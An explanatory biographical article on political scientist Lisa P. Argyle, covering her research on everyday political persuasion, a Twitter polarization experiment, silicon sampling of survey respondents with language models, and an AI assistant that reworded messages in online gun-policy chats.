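# Lisa P. Argyle: political scientist of everyday political talk and language models

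## Who is Lisa Argyle, and how did a scholar of political talk come to work with language models?

Lisa P. Argyle is an American political scientist who studies how ordinary people talk about politics and try to persuade one another. She is an associate professor of political science at Purdue University and a faculty affiliate of its Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), which studies the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence and how to govern it. She is known in large part for her work with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. With colleagues at Brigham Young University (BYU), she proposed using such a model to simulate people who answer opinion surveys, tested an AI assistant in online political arguments between strangers, and ran experiments on how well AI can persuade.

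Argyle's work with language models began only after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. By then she had written a dissertation on political persuasion and worked on a large field experiment on Twitter. Both dealt with why people argue about politics and how arguing affects them, and neither was about AI.

### Training and posts

Argyle earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2016 under M. Kent Jennings, who had studied since the 1960s how political attitudes form in families and change over a lifetime. Argyle then held a postdoctoral post at Princeton, according to Purdue University's faculty profile, *Lisa Argyle*. In 2018 Argyle joined BYU as an assistant professor, and in 2023 became associate co-principal investigator of the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a national survey of tens of thousands of Americans. Both dates come from CES's *Associate Co-PI Lisa Argyle*.

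Argyle probably moved to Purdue in time for the autumn term of 2025, though neither of the two pages that suggest this date gives the month. The department's welcome notice, in Purdue University's *Political Science News*, is undated but appears among notices of prizes from 2025. A profile that the Social Science and AI Lab at BYU dates to 14 November 2025 also lists Argyle at Purdue. The CES page still lists Argyle at BYU, as does PsyPost's news story *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (March 2026), probably because the story covered research that Argyle had published while at BYU.

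### Why people try to sway one another's votes

For more than half a century, political scientists have counted trying to influence other people's votes as a sign of political activism, like giving money or going to rallies. Surveys usually ask whether the respondent talked to anyone during the campaign and tried to show them why they should vote for or against a party or candidate. Researchers who count a yes as activism treat the persuader as a kind of unpaid campaign worker.

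Argyle's Santa Barbara dissertation, *The paradox of persuasion* (2016), disputes that picture. It asks why some people try to influence votes in everyday conversation while others only talk politics. Argyle used three large surveys. The 2012 American National Election Studies covered a presidential election year. The Youth-Parent Political Socialization Panel, which Jennings had helped to start in 1965, followed the same people over decades, providing the kind of data needed to study how behaviour changes with age. The 2008 National Annenberg Election Studies phone survey ran throughout the campaign, so Argyle could look for a rise in persuasion as the vote approached.

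Argyle found little sign that persuading others is a form of campaign work. Belonging to an organization or being contacted by a campaign did not drive persuasion as it drives other political activity. Persuasion did not increase as expected near election day or in close races, and it did not lead people on to more demanding kinds of activity. It also declined as people aged, whereas many other forms of participation do not.

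People who followed political news and found politics interesting tried to persuade others more often, as did people whose friends and relatives disagreed with them or had tried to persuade them. Internal efficacy, the sense that one understands politics well enough to take part, also predicted persuasion, but external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself, did not. This contrast is perhaps the most telling result in the thesis, since someone who argues to change who governs should care whether government responds.

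Argyle concluded that persuasion is better understood as "discursive participation," in which people argue partly to work out what they think and who they are politically, and to make sense of events among the people they know. The paradox in the title is presumably that trying to influence someone else's vote has so much to do with the persuader.

These findings rest on what people said about themselves. If a respondent reports trying to persuade a brother-in-law, we still don't know what either of them said or whether the brother-in-law changed his vote. People who care about politics may also be more likely to remember an ordinary chat as an attempt at persuasion, which would inflate the link between interest and persuading. The link with disagreement may exist either because disagreement provokes people to argue or because people who argue draw out disagreement that others would have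 kept to themselves.

To find out whether ordinary persuasion works, researchers have to observe the people whom others try to persuade. A team led from Northwestern University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has since done so. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) found that far more attempts by ordinary citizens succeeded than backfired on divisive issues. This is compatible with Argyle's argument, since people may have private reasons for arguing and still be rather good at it.

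### A month of tweets from the other side

In Argyle's best-known early paper, she and her colleagues avoided the problem of self-reports by running an experiment. The sociologist Christopher Bail of Duke University was the first author, and the other nine are listed alphabetically, so Argyle's second place doesn't indicate how the work was divided. The team wanted to test a popular remedy for political division. If social media users live in "echo chambers", where they mostly see views like their own, then showing them opposing views should make them more moderate. The rival hypothesis was that people would argue back in their heads and become more convinced of their own views. The team registered both predictions in advance, along with a third, that any backfire would be more likely among conservatives.

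For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 the participants answered ten policy questions, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later the researchers offered a random part of the sample $11 to follow a bot, an automated account, for a month, without saying what it would post. Every day the bot retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the opposite side from the participant, drawn at random from a list of 4,176 political accounts.

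About 65% of the invited Democrats and 57% of the invited Republicans agreed to follow the bot. To check whether they read its tweets, the team offered them up to $18 more for answering weekly questions about the tweets and for naming an animal whose picture the bot posted twice a day and then deleted. About 62% of followers could answer all the questions about content, and half could name the animal every time.

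At the end of the month, Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot were 0.12 points more conservative than the comparison group, after adjustment for their initial views (p = 0.008). Democrats invited to follow the conservative bot were 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.45). So the remedy moderated neither party and seems to have made matters slightly worse among Republicans.

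Bail and colleagues also gave a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. It is tempting to conclude that the more people read, the more they hardened. The numbers do not really support that, because of how this kind of estimate works. The analyst takes the average effect across everyone invited and credits all of it to those who complied:

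effect on compliers = effect of the invitation ÷ share of invited people who complied

The estimated effect on compliers grows as the definition of a complier gets stricter, because the effect on everyone invited, 0.12, is divided by a smaller share. Only 53 of the 316 invited Republicans in the analysis, about 17%, met the strictest definition, and 0.12 divided by 0.17 is roughly 0.7, not far from the published 0.60. The evidence for the larger estimate is almost as strong (the t-statistic is 2.53 for the strictest group and 2.68 for everyone invited). But 0.12 is the safer number, because the larger estimate also assumes that the bot had no effect on a Republican who followed it for a month but got one question wrong, which is hard to believe.

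The team also acknowledged that the participants were frequent Twitter users who identified with a party and were paid to read, so the result may not apply to independents or to people who would scroll past the messages. The researchers could not tell why Republicans moved. The cause might have been exposure to politics in general rather than to opposing views, the greater number of women and minority voices in the liberal bot's feed, or resentment of elites, since every message came from a prominent account. The team suggested that messages from non-elites, or offline contact, might work better, which would be the kind of everyday exchange Argyle had studied in her dissertation.

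### Does persuading make the persuader more extreme?

At BYU, Argyle returned to everyday persuasion with Jeremy Pope, a fellow political scientist there. Scholars often suspect that people with strong views take part in politics more, and that taking part strengthens their views further. In *Does Political Participation Contribute to Polarization in the United States?* (2022), Argyle and Pope looked for both effects in existing surveys, including panels that had questioned the same people more than once. They found that people with more extreme attitudes were more likely to participate, but of the forms of participation they examined, only persuading others appeared to predict greater polarization later.

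This gives persuasion an importance that the dissertation had not claimed for it, but it does not prove that arguing makes people extreme. Argyle and Pope say that persuasion shows the correlation and timing that a feedback loop requires, but these alone do not establish one. Someone whose views are already hardening might start lecturing friends before a survey detects the change. Still, the result fits well with the earlier finding that persuaders are partly working out their own identities, since people who argue to settle what they think could plausibly come to hold their views more firmly.

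"Polarization" in these two papers means ideological polarization, or distance in opinions. Political scientists distinguish it from affective polarization, which *Affective polarization and habits of political participation* (Phillips, 2023) defines as relative dislike of opposing partisans. Someone can hold middling views on tax and immigration and still detest the other party. Researchers usually measure ideological polarization by asking people to place themselves or the parties from left to right, and affective polarization by asking how much they like or dislike each party. The difference matters for Argyle's later work, where the aim is often to make people think better of their opponents without changing their positions.

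There is now a good deal of evidence on the first half of the spiral. In *Does polarization increase participation?*, Kołczyńska (2025) pooled 104 estimates from 25 articles and found that individuals who are more polarized, in either sense, do participate more, even after she corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. She found no such effect of ideological polarization on turnout at the level of whole political systems. Voting is the subject of 78 of the estimates. All of them concern the path from polarization to participation, so her review does not cover the return path, where Argyle and Pope place persuasion.

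### GPT-3 and the group at BYU

By the early 2020s, Argyle had reason to think that everyday persuasion matters, but she had no easy way to study it closely. Surveys record that a conversation took place. Experiments can change what one side says, but someone then has to play that side in the same manner hundreds or thousands of times, which people are bad at. As PsyPost notes, an actor in a persuasion experiment may shift tone, let an expression slip or put social pressure on the other person, and any of these could affect the result.

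A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that might follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. If the prompt reads "I am a strong Republican from Ohio, and in 2016 I voted for", the probabilities for the next word amount to a guess about how such a person voted, which a researcher can compare with real survey data. The Social Science and AI Lab compares writing prompts to communicating with people.

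OpenAI's original GPT-3 did little more than continue text in this way. Developers now usually add post-training, a stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers. This makes models far easier to use, but it can also cause problems for social scientists, because a model trained to be courteous and even-handed may simulate an angry voter poorly.

*Out of One, Many*, the BYU group's first paper to use GPT-3 on survey respondents, has three authors from political science (Argyle, Ethan Busby and Joshua Gubler) and three from computer science (Nancy Fulda, Christopher Rytting and David Wingate). Busby and Gubler are both political psychologists. Busby works on how democracies should respond to extremism, and Gubler studies how to reduce prejudice and polarization and heads BYU's Middle Eastern Studies program. Rytting was a student at the time. Wingate holds a doctorate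 in computer science from the University of Michigan and did postdoctoral work at MIT.

The public record does not settle who did what. Judging by their departments, the political scientists probably brought the questions and the survey data, and the computer scientists ran the model. Author order helps only a little. Gubler's *Publications*, a web page with full author lists, has six joint papers on language models from 2023 to 2025. Argyle is first on four of them, but three of those are in strict alphabetical order and the fourth very nearly is. On the other two, computer science students are listed ahead of their alphabetical place, so they probably led the work. Rytting is first on a 2023 paper about using language models to code social science data, and Alex Lyman is first on a 2025 paper about the tension between post-training and faithful simulation.

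Argyle, Busby, Gubler and Wingate are on all six papers, Rytting is on three and Fulda is on two. Bail, who worked with Argyle on the Twitter experiment, worked with her again on the 2023 study of an AI assistant in political conversations.

The collaboration has since become the Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL) at BYU, which looks for constructive uses of AI in civic life. The four regulars are its faculty members, Lyman is a doctoral student there, and about a dozen other students work on its projects. Several projects are close to Argyle's earlier work on political talk. One uses AI to coach people through divisive political conversations. Another gives the same kind of AI persuader different voices. In its early results, male and female voices persuade equally well overall, but listeners penalize a female voice when its views clash with gender stereotypes. Lab members have also been organizing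 other political scientists to agree on standards for checking research that relies on language models.

The partnership has continued since Argyle's move. The lab's profile, BYU's *Lisa Argyle*, lists her as a research professor there in addition to her Purdue post. In 2026 she wrote an essay, *AI All The Way Down*, with her fellow political scientists Busby and Gubler. The essay describes the promise of AI for quantitative social science and warns of an infinite regress, in which researchers rely on AI without grounding the work in anything outside it.

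## Can a language model stand in for survey respondents?

In *Out of One, Many*, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in *Political Analysis* in 2023, Argyle and the BYU group proposed that a language model can stand in for survey respondents for some purposes. Language models are often criticized for absorbing the prejudices in the text they learn from. The group argued that a model contains many biases, which belong to many kinds of people, and that the right prompt can bring out one group's views at a time. They called a set of respondents simulated in this way a silicon sample. Most researchers had treated the bias as a single slant that developers should remove.

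### How a silicon sample works

The researchers start with a real person who answered a survey. They turn that person's traits into short first-person sentences, which they call a backstory, and add a sentence for GPT-3 to finish. To simulate votes, they used up to ten traits, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. Part of a backstory might read "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." GPT-3 then finishes the sentence "In 2016, I voted for".

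The researchers add up the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to next words that point to the same candidate, ignore words that point to neither, and rescale the two totals so that they sum to 1. To take invented numbers, suppose GPT-3 gives 0.40 to "Donald", 0.15 to "Trump", 0.03 to "Hillary" and 0.02 to "Clinton", and spreads the rest over irrelevant words. The probability of a Trump vote is then

(0.40 + 0.15) ÷ (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.02) ≈ 0.92

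Since this is above 0.5, the researchers count the simulated respondent as a Trump voter and compare that with the vote the real person reported.

People who write online are not a fair cross-section of voters, so a model's own mix of people is skewed. Drawing the backstories from a representative survey is meant to correct this. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the overall share of the vote is

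P(V) = sum over all backstories of P(V | B) × P(B)

P(B) is how common a backstory is, and P(V | B) is the chance of the vote given that backstory. Suppose the model's own mix is 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans, and that in the model Democrats have a 5% chance of voting for Trump and Republicans a 95% chance. Without any adjustment, the model's estimate of Trump's share would be 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 32%. If a survey finds equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the researchers use equal numbers of backstories from each party and get 50%.

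This replaces only P(B). If the model is wrong about how Republicans vote, the error passes straight through, however representative the backstories are. So the method depends on P(V | B), and this is where algorithmic fidelity comes in: the degree to which a model, given a group's description, reproduces that group's patterns of ideas, attitudes and circumstances. Argyle and colleagues asked for evidence on four criteria:

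- Social Science Turing Test: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: people who read an answer can infer key traits in the backstory.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the backstory and question in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, traits and behaviour as human data.

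Argyle and her coauthors asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. They set no numerical pass mark, because the right statistic depends on the data and the field. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves plenty of room to disagree about whether a model has passed.

### Three tests of GPT-3

The first test used an earlier survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for 2,107 of those respondents and had GPT-3 use them to produce matching lists. They hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists from both sources. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's came from a person. They guessed the respondent's party correctly about 60% of the time for human lists and about seven points less often for GPT-3's. Chance would give 33%. Four words give a judge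 little to go on, so this was an easy version of a Turing test.

The second test compared simulated votes with those reported in the American National Election Studies (ANES). The table gives the tetrachoric correlation, a measure of association between two yes-or-no variables where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The figures in brackets are the share of respondents whose simulated and reported votes agreed.

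| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 (85%) | 0.92 (87%) | 0.94 (89%) |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 (74%) | 0.71 (74%) | 0.84 (82%) |
| Pure independents | 0.31 (59%) | 0.41 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |

The overall match is impressive for a program that nobody had trained to predict votes, and it held in 2020 even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included the respondent's party, which makes it easy to guess that a strong Democrat voted for the Democrat. When the team removed parts of the backstory, they found that party predicted the vote better than ideology did, though no single trait accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. Among independents in 2020, where party gives no help, GPT-3 did hardly better than chance. The team replied, correctly, that political scientists also find independents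 especially hard to predict, but pollsters usually need more help with independents than with strong partisans.

High agreement can also mislead when almost everyone in a group votes the same way. In 2016 the simulated and real votes of liberals agreed 95% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, was only 0.25. Nearly all liberals voted for Clinton, so predicting Clinton for all of them would also have looked accurate.

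GPT-3's vote shares were close to the survey's in 2012 (39.1% for Romney, compared with 40.4% in the survey) but less close later. In 2020, Trump's share was 47.2% with GPT-3 and 41.2% in the survey. In a two-candidate vote, a six-point error in one candidate's share changes the margin by twelve points, which is too much for forecasting an election.

In the third test, GPT-3 received a mock interview containing a respondent's real answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and had to supply the twelfth. The team repeated this for each question and each of 4,270 respondents, then analysed the 1,782 cases with complete answers. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly answers to each pair of questions were associated. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average, and pairs strongly associated in the human data tended to be strongly associated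 in GPT-3's answers too. This was the team's most demanding test of pattern correspondence, but predicting one answer from eleven real ones is much easier than simulating all of a respondent's answers.

Argyle and colleagues concluded that, in American politics, researchers could "confidently" use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects, for example by trying out question wordings or looking for relationships worth studying. GPT-3's part of the first test cost $29. The team also described language models as possible "surrogates" for human respondents, usable "in the absence of human data", and many readers took away this stronger idea. The team did not claim to simulate particular individuals, and they warned that people could use such models for manipulation and fraud. Busby said in a March 2023 BYU news release, *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next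 election?*, that surveying artificial personas should not replace surveying real people, and he described the aim as "augmenting our ability rather than replacing it."

### Close averages, distorted relationships

Five political scientists at Vanderbilt University, including Bisbee and Clinton, soon put the idea to a harder test in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They had ChatGPT 3.5 take on the traits of 7,530 real ANES respondents, about 30 times each, and rate groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

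The simulated ratings were close to the human ones on average but varied too little, which would make a researcher too confident in any estimate based on them. The relationships between traits and ratings matched less well. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how much each trait shifted a rating, and 48% of these estimates differed significantly from the human ones. In 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all the estimates, the sign flipped, so a trait that made real people warmer towards a group made simulated people cooler, or the reverse. The results also shifted with small changes in wording, and the same prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023 because the underlying model had changed.

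Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) replied in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, a paper on how to draw conclusions from language models, that the two teams had measured different things. They say the 2022 paper dealt with averages and with relationships between traits and attitudes, while Bisbee and colleagues dealt with variation, and that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. This is a fair reply on variation, but it does not address the flipped signs, which concern the relationships between traits and attitudes that the 2022 paper said GPT-3 reproduced.

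A stronger reply is that Bisbee and colleagues used a different model, prompt and set of questions. They acknowledged that ChatGPT's post-training biased it against judging social groups. They repeated parts of the analysis with GPT-4 and an open model, but both had also been trained to follow instructions.

### Does post-training spoil the simulation?

To isolate the effect of post-training, the BYU group compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*). In their first study, they gave all twelve versions the same 450 prompts. Each prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a Muslim who dislikes atheists, and asked for that person's opinion. GPT-4o coded the answers, after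 the team had checked its coding against human coders.

The base models refused about 2% of the time, and the post-trained ones up to ten times as often. Given the same prompt, the post-trained models moralized in about 40% of answers, compared with about 1% for the base models. An instruction not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant reduced this, but almost a quarter of the answers still contained assistant-like commentary. A third of the prompts called for dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the post-trained models' answers, so a researcher using the post-trained models to study prejudice would miss much of it.

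But when the team asked for opinions on cargo shorts, which have no obvious connection with religion or race, the post-trained models were slightly more likely than base models to give an opinion and keep it consistent with the prompt. In the second study, Lyman and colleagues repeated the four-word task from the 2022 paper with traits from 1,322 human respondents. Almost no model refused, and the post-trained models were better at giving four words and stopping. They also mentioned social groups about as often as people did, while base models mentioned them too often. However, the post-trained models were too positive about the parties. Both humans and base models described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and post-training shrank that gap. Treating the parties more evenly might be desirable in a chatbot, but it makes the simulation less accurate.

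Overall, the team found "only limited correspondence" between the simulated and human answers. The result is notable because it came from Argyle's own group, on a task where GPT-3 had done well. The base models fell short too, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Lyman and colleagues warn against concluding that silicon sampling fails in general, since they chose models and prompts to isolate the effect of post-training rather than to find the best possible simulation. They suggest that social scientists help build models suited to their own work.

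In a similar project, *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have since trained a base model on 21.4 million interactions, because they think post-training makes models too uniform and agreeable to simulate people well. Their small model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks, more than any single leading commercial model. This supports the idea that models can simulate people better if developers train them to. But the model's largest gains were in conversation and social tasks, so the results do not show whether such a model would reproduce the spread of opinion in a survey.

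### Newer models, harder tests

Some later results are encouraging. In a 2024 study cited by Lyman and colleagues, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the results of 476 experimental treatments and found a correlation of 0.85 with the human results. This is a different task from describing a population, and a model may predict treatment effects well even if its simulated people are too alike.

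In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three open language models some of a respondent's answers from a 2024 Taiwanese survey and had them predict the answers to entirely different questions. The models were right 52% of the time. A conventional statistical model trained on data from other people in the same population did only six percentage points better. Accuracy ranged from 67% on partisan attitudes to 23% on sovereignty, so accuracy on one political topic is a poor guide to accuracy on another, even within one survey.

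Ku also found that the conventional models' predictions varied too little, probably because they give the best guess for each person. If 70% of a group would answer yes, the best guess for every member is yes, so the predictions are unanimous. Too little variation is therefore not unique to language models, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to use their answers as a survey.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) present the strongest evidence against silicon samples in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They noticed that earlier tests mostly compared answers question by question, so a simulation could score well even if its simulated respondents held combinations of opinions that no real person holds. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Their score takes this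 distance for the people the simulation covers poorly and compares it with the same distance among real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample is as good as another sample of humans, and higher scores are worse.

On the 2024 ANES, six models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, scored between 1.28 and 1.37 (lower is better). Drawing each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring which opinions go together, scored 1.25. A simple statistical model that also used the links between pairs of questions scored 1.09. The World Values Survey showed the same pattern. Some models matched or beat the separate draws when they were larger, reasoned more or had a longer record of earlier answers, but none matched the simple statistical model.

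The comparison favors the statistical methods a little, since they had access to the real answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the language models' totals to match the human ones, the models' scores on the ANES fell to between 1.18 and 1.23, slightly better than separate draws. So the language models capture something about which opinions go together, but less than a basic statistical model can learn from the survey itself. Some language models produced too many typical people, and others produced people unlike anyone in the survey.

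This also weakens the third GPT-3 test as evidence. Kumagae and Kaneko found that separate draws scored about as well as real people on one overall measure of correlations, even though separate draws contain no links between answers. A poor set of respondents can therefore match real correlations closely on average.

Errors also differ across groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reviews work in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, who found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a 2026 comparison of five open models with 193 people, the models rated historically marginalized groups more negatively than the people did. Lyman and colleagues had found post-trained models too positive about political parties, so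 researchers cannot fix the problem by shifting every answer in one direction. BYU's news release mentioned the hope of simulating populations that are difficult to reach, but those are the groups for which researchers have the least human data to check the results.

### When can researchers trust the output?

In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, Argyle's group set out rules for using language models in research. Researchers should first say what they want to learn about, because a model that estimates an average well may be useless for estimating variation. They should then check the model in every study, against a standard they chose beforehand and preferably registered publicly. A good result in one study isn't enough to justify using the model in another, even if the tasks look alike. Researchers should also report the exact model, date, settings and prompts.

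The group treats failures more leniently. They argue that one failure does not show that a model lacks a capacity, although one success shows that it may have it. A model may fail because no language model can do the task, because that particular model can't, because post-training interferes, or because the prompt is poor. This argument is logically sound, but it makes silicon sampling hard to refute, since a defender can always propose another prompt. The group itself warns that researchers may waste effort looking for an improvement that never comes.

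These rules narrow the 2022 claim. The original paper said fidelity had to be established for each model and subject, but suggested that researchers could then use silicon samples before collecting any human data. By 2025 the group wanted a new check for each use. For studies that simulate the spread of opinion in a population, Lyman and colleagues recommend collecting at least a few human answers for comparison. This saves less money, and the method makes most sense where a small human sample can correct a large simulated one. *Beyond the Mean*, a 2026 conference paper, tests that arrangement on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, because simulated answers still have skewed totals, poorly calibrated variation and weakened relationships between variables.

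Other researchers propose a similarly limited role for the models. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends treating them as pattern matchers that can make predictions under stated conditions, not as a substitute for statistical inference. Even optimists make fairly modest claims. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the remaining problems tractable and think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain that better prompts and extra training may make simulated people look more like real ones, which is useful for exploring ideas, but don't provide the formal statistical guarantees needed to confirm a hypothesis.

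## Can an AI assistant make political arguments between strangers go better?

While the BYU group was simulating people with GPT-3, it also used the model to help real people talk to each other. In October 2022 the team paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws to discuss them in an online chat. In some chats, GPT-3 offered one of the two people more considerate versions of what they had just written. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, report that the other person then rated the conversation more highly, and that both people became somewhat more respectful of their opponents without changing their minds about guns. Ordinary people wrote the messages in this study, unlike those in the 2018 Twitter experiment, which came from prominent accounts.

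### How the assistant worked

Mediators teach people how to make an opponent feel heard, but they reach few people who argue online, and their advice is easy to forget in a heated moment. The team wanted software to give the same advice just before someone sends a message.

In a chat with the assistant, only one partner had access to it. In every other turn, the platform held back that person's first message of more than four words, whatever its tone, and asked GPT-3 for three rewordings:

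- Restatement repeats the other person's main point before making one's own.
- Validation acknowledges the other person's view as legitimate, without agreeing with it.
- Politeness softens the wording.

Each rewording came from a separate prompt containing instructions, three examples of gun-control arguments with a good rewording, the latest turns of the live chat and the new message. GPT-3 continued the pattern in the examples, so the team did not have to retrain it. The instructions were to keep the intent of the message and add no information. The user saw the three suggestions in random order and could send one, edit one or keep the original.

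In an example from *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, a 2023 preprint by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, the original message was "Not true. We still check backgrounds." The polite version was "Actually, I think that our background checks are pretty thorough."

The team focused on tone because earlier research had found that people benefit from feeling understood even when nobody changes position, and because they wanted a tool that pushed no political agenda. Psychologists call the tone the team wanted "conversational receptiveness," which *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) defines as using language to show a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. A receptive speaker hedges claims and acknowledges the other side, but need not concede anything. The rewordings users chose had more of these features than the original messages.

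The researchers checked whether the content had stayed the same by sorting messages by topic, and found no difference between the originals and the rewordings. This is a weak test, because a rewording can stay on topic and still change the claim. In the example above, the writer said that background checks exist, and GPT-3 added that they are thorough. In another example from the preprint, the writer argued that mentally unstable people are usually stable enough to get a gun. GPT-3 replaced this with a defense of gun ownership by mentally *stable* people, after the line "we don't want mentally unstable people to have guns."

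### What happened in the chats

The team recruited participants through a survey firm, Bovitz. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or should be looser, then randomly assigned the pairs to chat with or without the assistant. Of the 1,574 participants, 521 had the assistant, 523 had a partner with the assistant, and 530 were in chats without it.

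The platform offered rewordings 2,742 times, and users accepted one 1,798 times, or about two-thirds of the time. BYU Political Science Department's *The Political Science Post* (2024) mistakenly gives 2,742 as the number accepted. Both totals may be double the true figures, which would leave the acceptance rate unchanged. The published paper analyses "all 899" messages that a rewording replaced, exactly half of 1,798, and 2,742 offers would mean more than five per assisted chat, although the team had planned to end chats after four.

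After the chat, participants answered five questions about the conversation's quality, such as whether they felt heard and understood. Four more questions measured democratic reciprocity, which is the willingness to see opposing views as reasonable and deserving of respect while still disagreeing. For example, participants said whether they agreed that "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation." Reciprocity differs from low affective polarization, since someone can dislike gun-rights supporters and still accept that they have good reasons. The paper's definition also includes granting opponents the same right to advocate their views that one wants for oneself, but questions about respect and understanding do not measure this directly.

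In chats long enough for the assistant to offer at least one rewording, the partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. In full-length chats, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations more highly, which makes sense because the rewordings were meant to make their partners feel understood. But their own reciprocity rose to nearly the same level as their partners'. The effects on partners were largest in pairs that had disagreed most at the start.

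Views on gun policy moved by 8 or 9 points on a 100-point scale, counting changes in either direction, with or without the assistant. Busby told Nautilus that the team had intended to leave opinions alone. Argyle told The Daily Universe, BYU's student newspaper, that she tries to keep her expectations realistic and was "pleasantly surprised" by the results.

### Do more suggestions help more?

Only 698 participants, or 44%, were in chats that lasted long enough for all four offers. The table shows how much this matters, using average scores from the preprint, where the scales were slightly different. The "divisiveness" score, where lower is better, combines questions about respecting and understanding opponents with a rating of how warmly people feel towards them.

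| Average score, from 0 to 1 | All chats | Long enough for one offer | Long enough for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: ordinary chat | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Quality: partner had assistant | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quality: had assistant | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Divisiveness: ordinary chat | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Divisiveness: partner had assistant | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Divisiveness: had assistant | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

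The first column is the safest comparison because it includes everyone the researchers randomly assigned. In that column, the partners did only 2 points better on each scale, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero (p = 0.07 for quality and 0.13 for divisiveness). The assistant was built to make people feel heard, and the question about that in the quality scale showed a clearer gain of 5 points (p = 0.04).

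The first column probably understates what the assistant can do, since it includes people whose chats ended before GPT-3 had offered anything. The other columns leave these people out by comparing chats of similar length, which is fair only if the assistant did not affect who kept talking. Argyle and colleagues found that chats with and without it lasted equally long on average. This is reassuring, but the assistant could still have kept some quarrelsome people in the chat and driven others away without changing the average. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) argues more generally that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, but that estimating the effect of the conversation that actually took place requires further assumptions.

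The team suggests that more exposure produces larger effects. They may be right, but they did not randomly assign the number of offers. People who received four offers were willing to keep talking to an opponent, and they may also have been more open to a considerate message. Settling this would require a trial that randomly varies the number of offers.

Nearly three months later, 80% of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and the team found no remaining effect. A change that lasted that long after one short chat would have been surprising. Any lasting benefit would probably require repeated use, which the experiment did not test.

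### Does the software put words in people's mouths?

Argyle and colleagues answer this worry by pointing out that users could always keep their own words, and did so about a third of the time. They compare the assistant to a human moderator who suggests better wording.

But users edited only nine suggestions in the experiment, so in practice they chose between their own words and GPT-3's. The two could be very different. In one worked example the researchers wrote for GPT-3, a message beginning "You communist!" becomes one beginning "Thank you for telling me that." Someone who sends the second version has chosen to be courteous but may not feel grateful.

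The user's freedom to choose also does little for the person reading the message. The consent form told everyone that some participants might receive suggestions about their messages, but neither it nor the tutorial for users mentioned AI. A reader who sees an accurate summary of their own argument will naturally assume that the other person understood it, but GPT-3 may have written the summary. If the users' higher reciprocity is real, their respect was at least partly sincere. But that result comes from the longer chats, and in the full sample the preprint found almost no effect on users.

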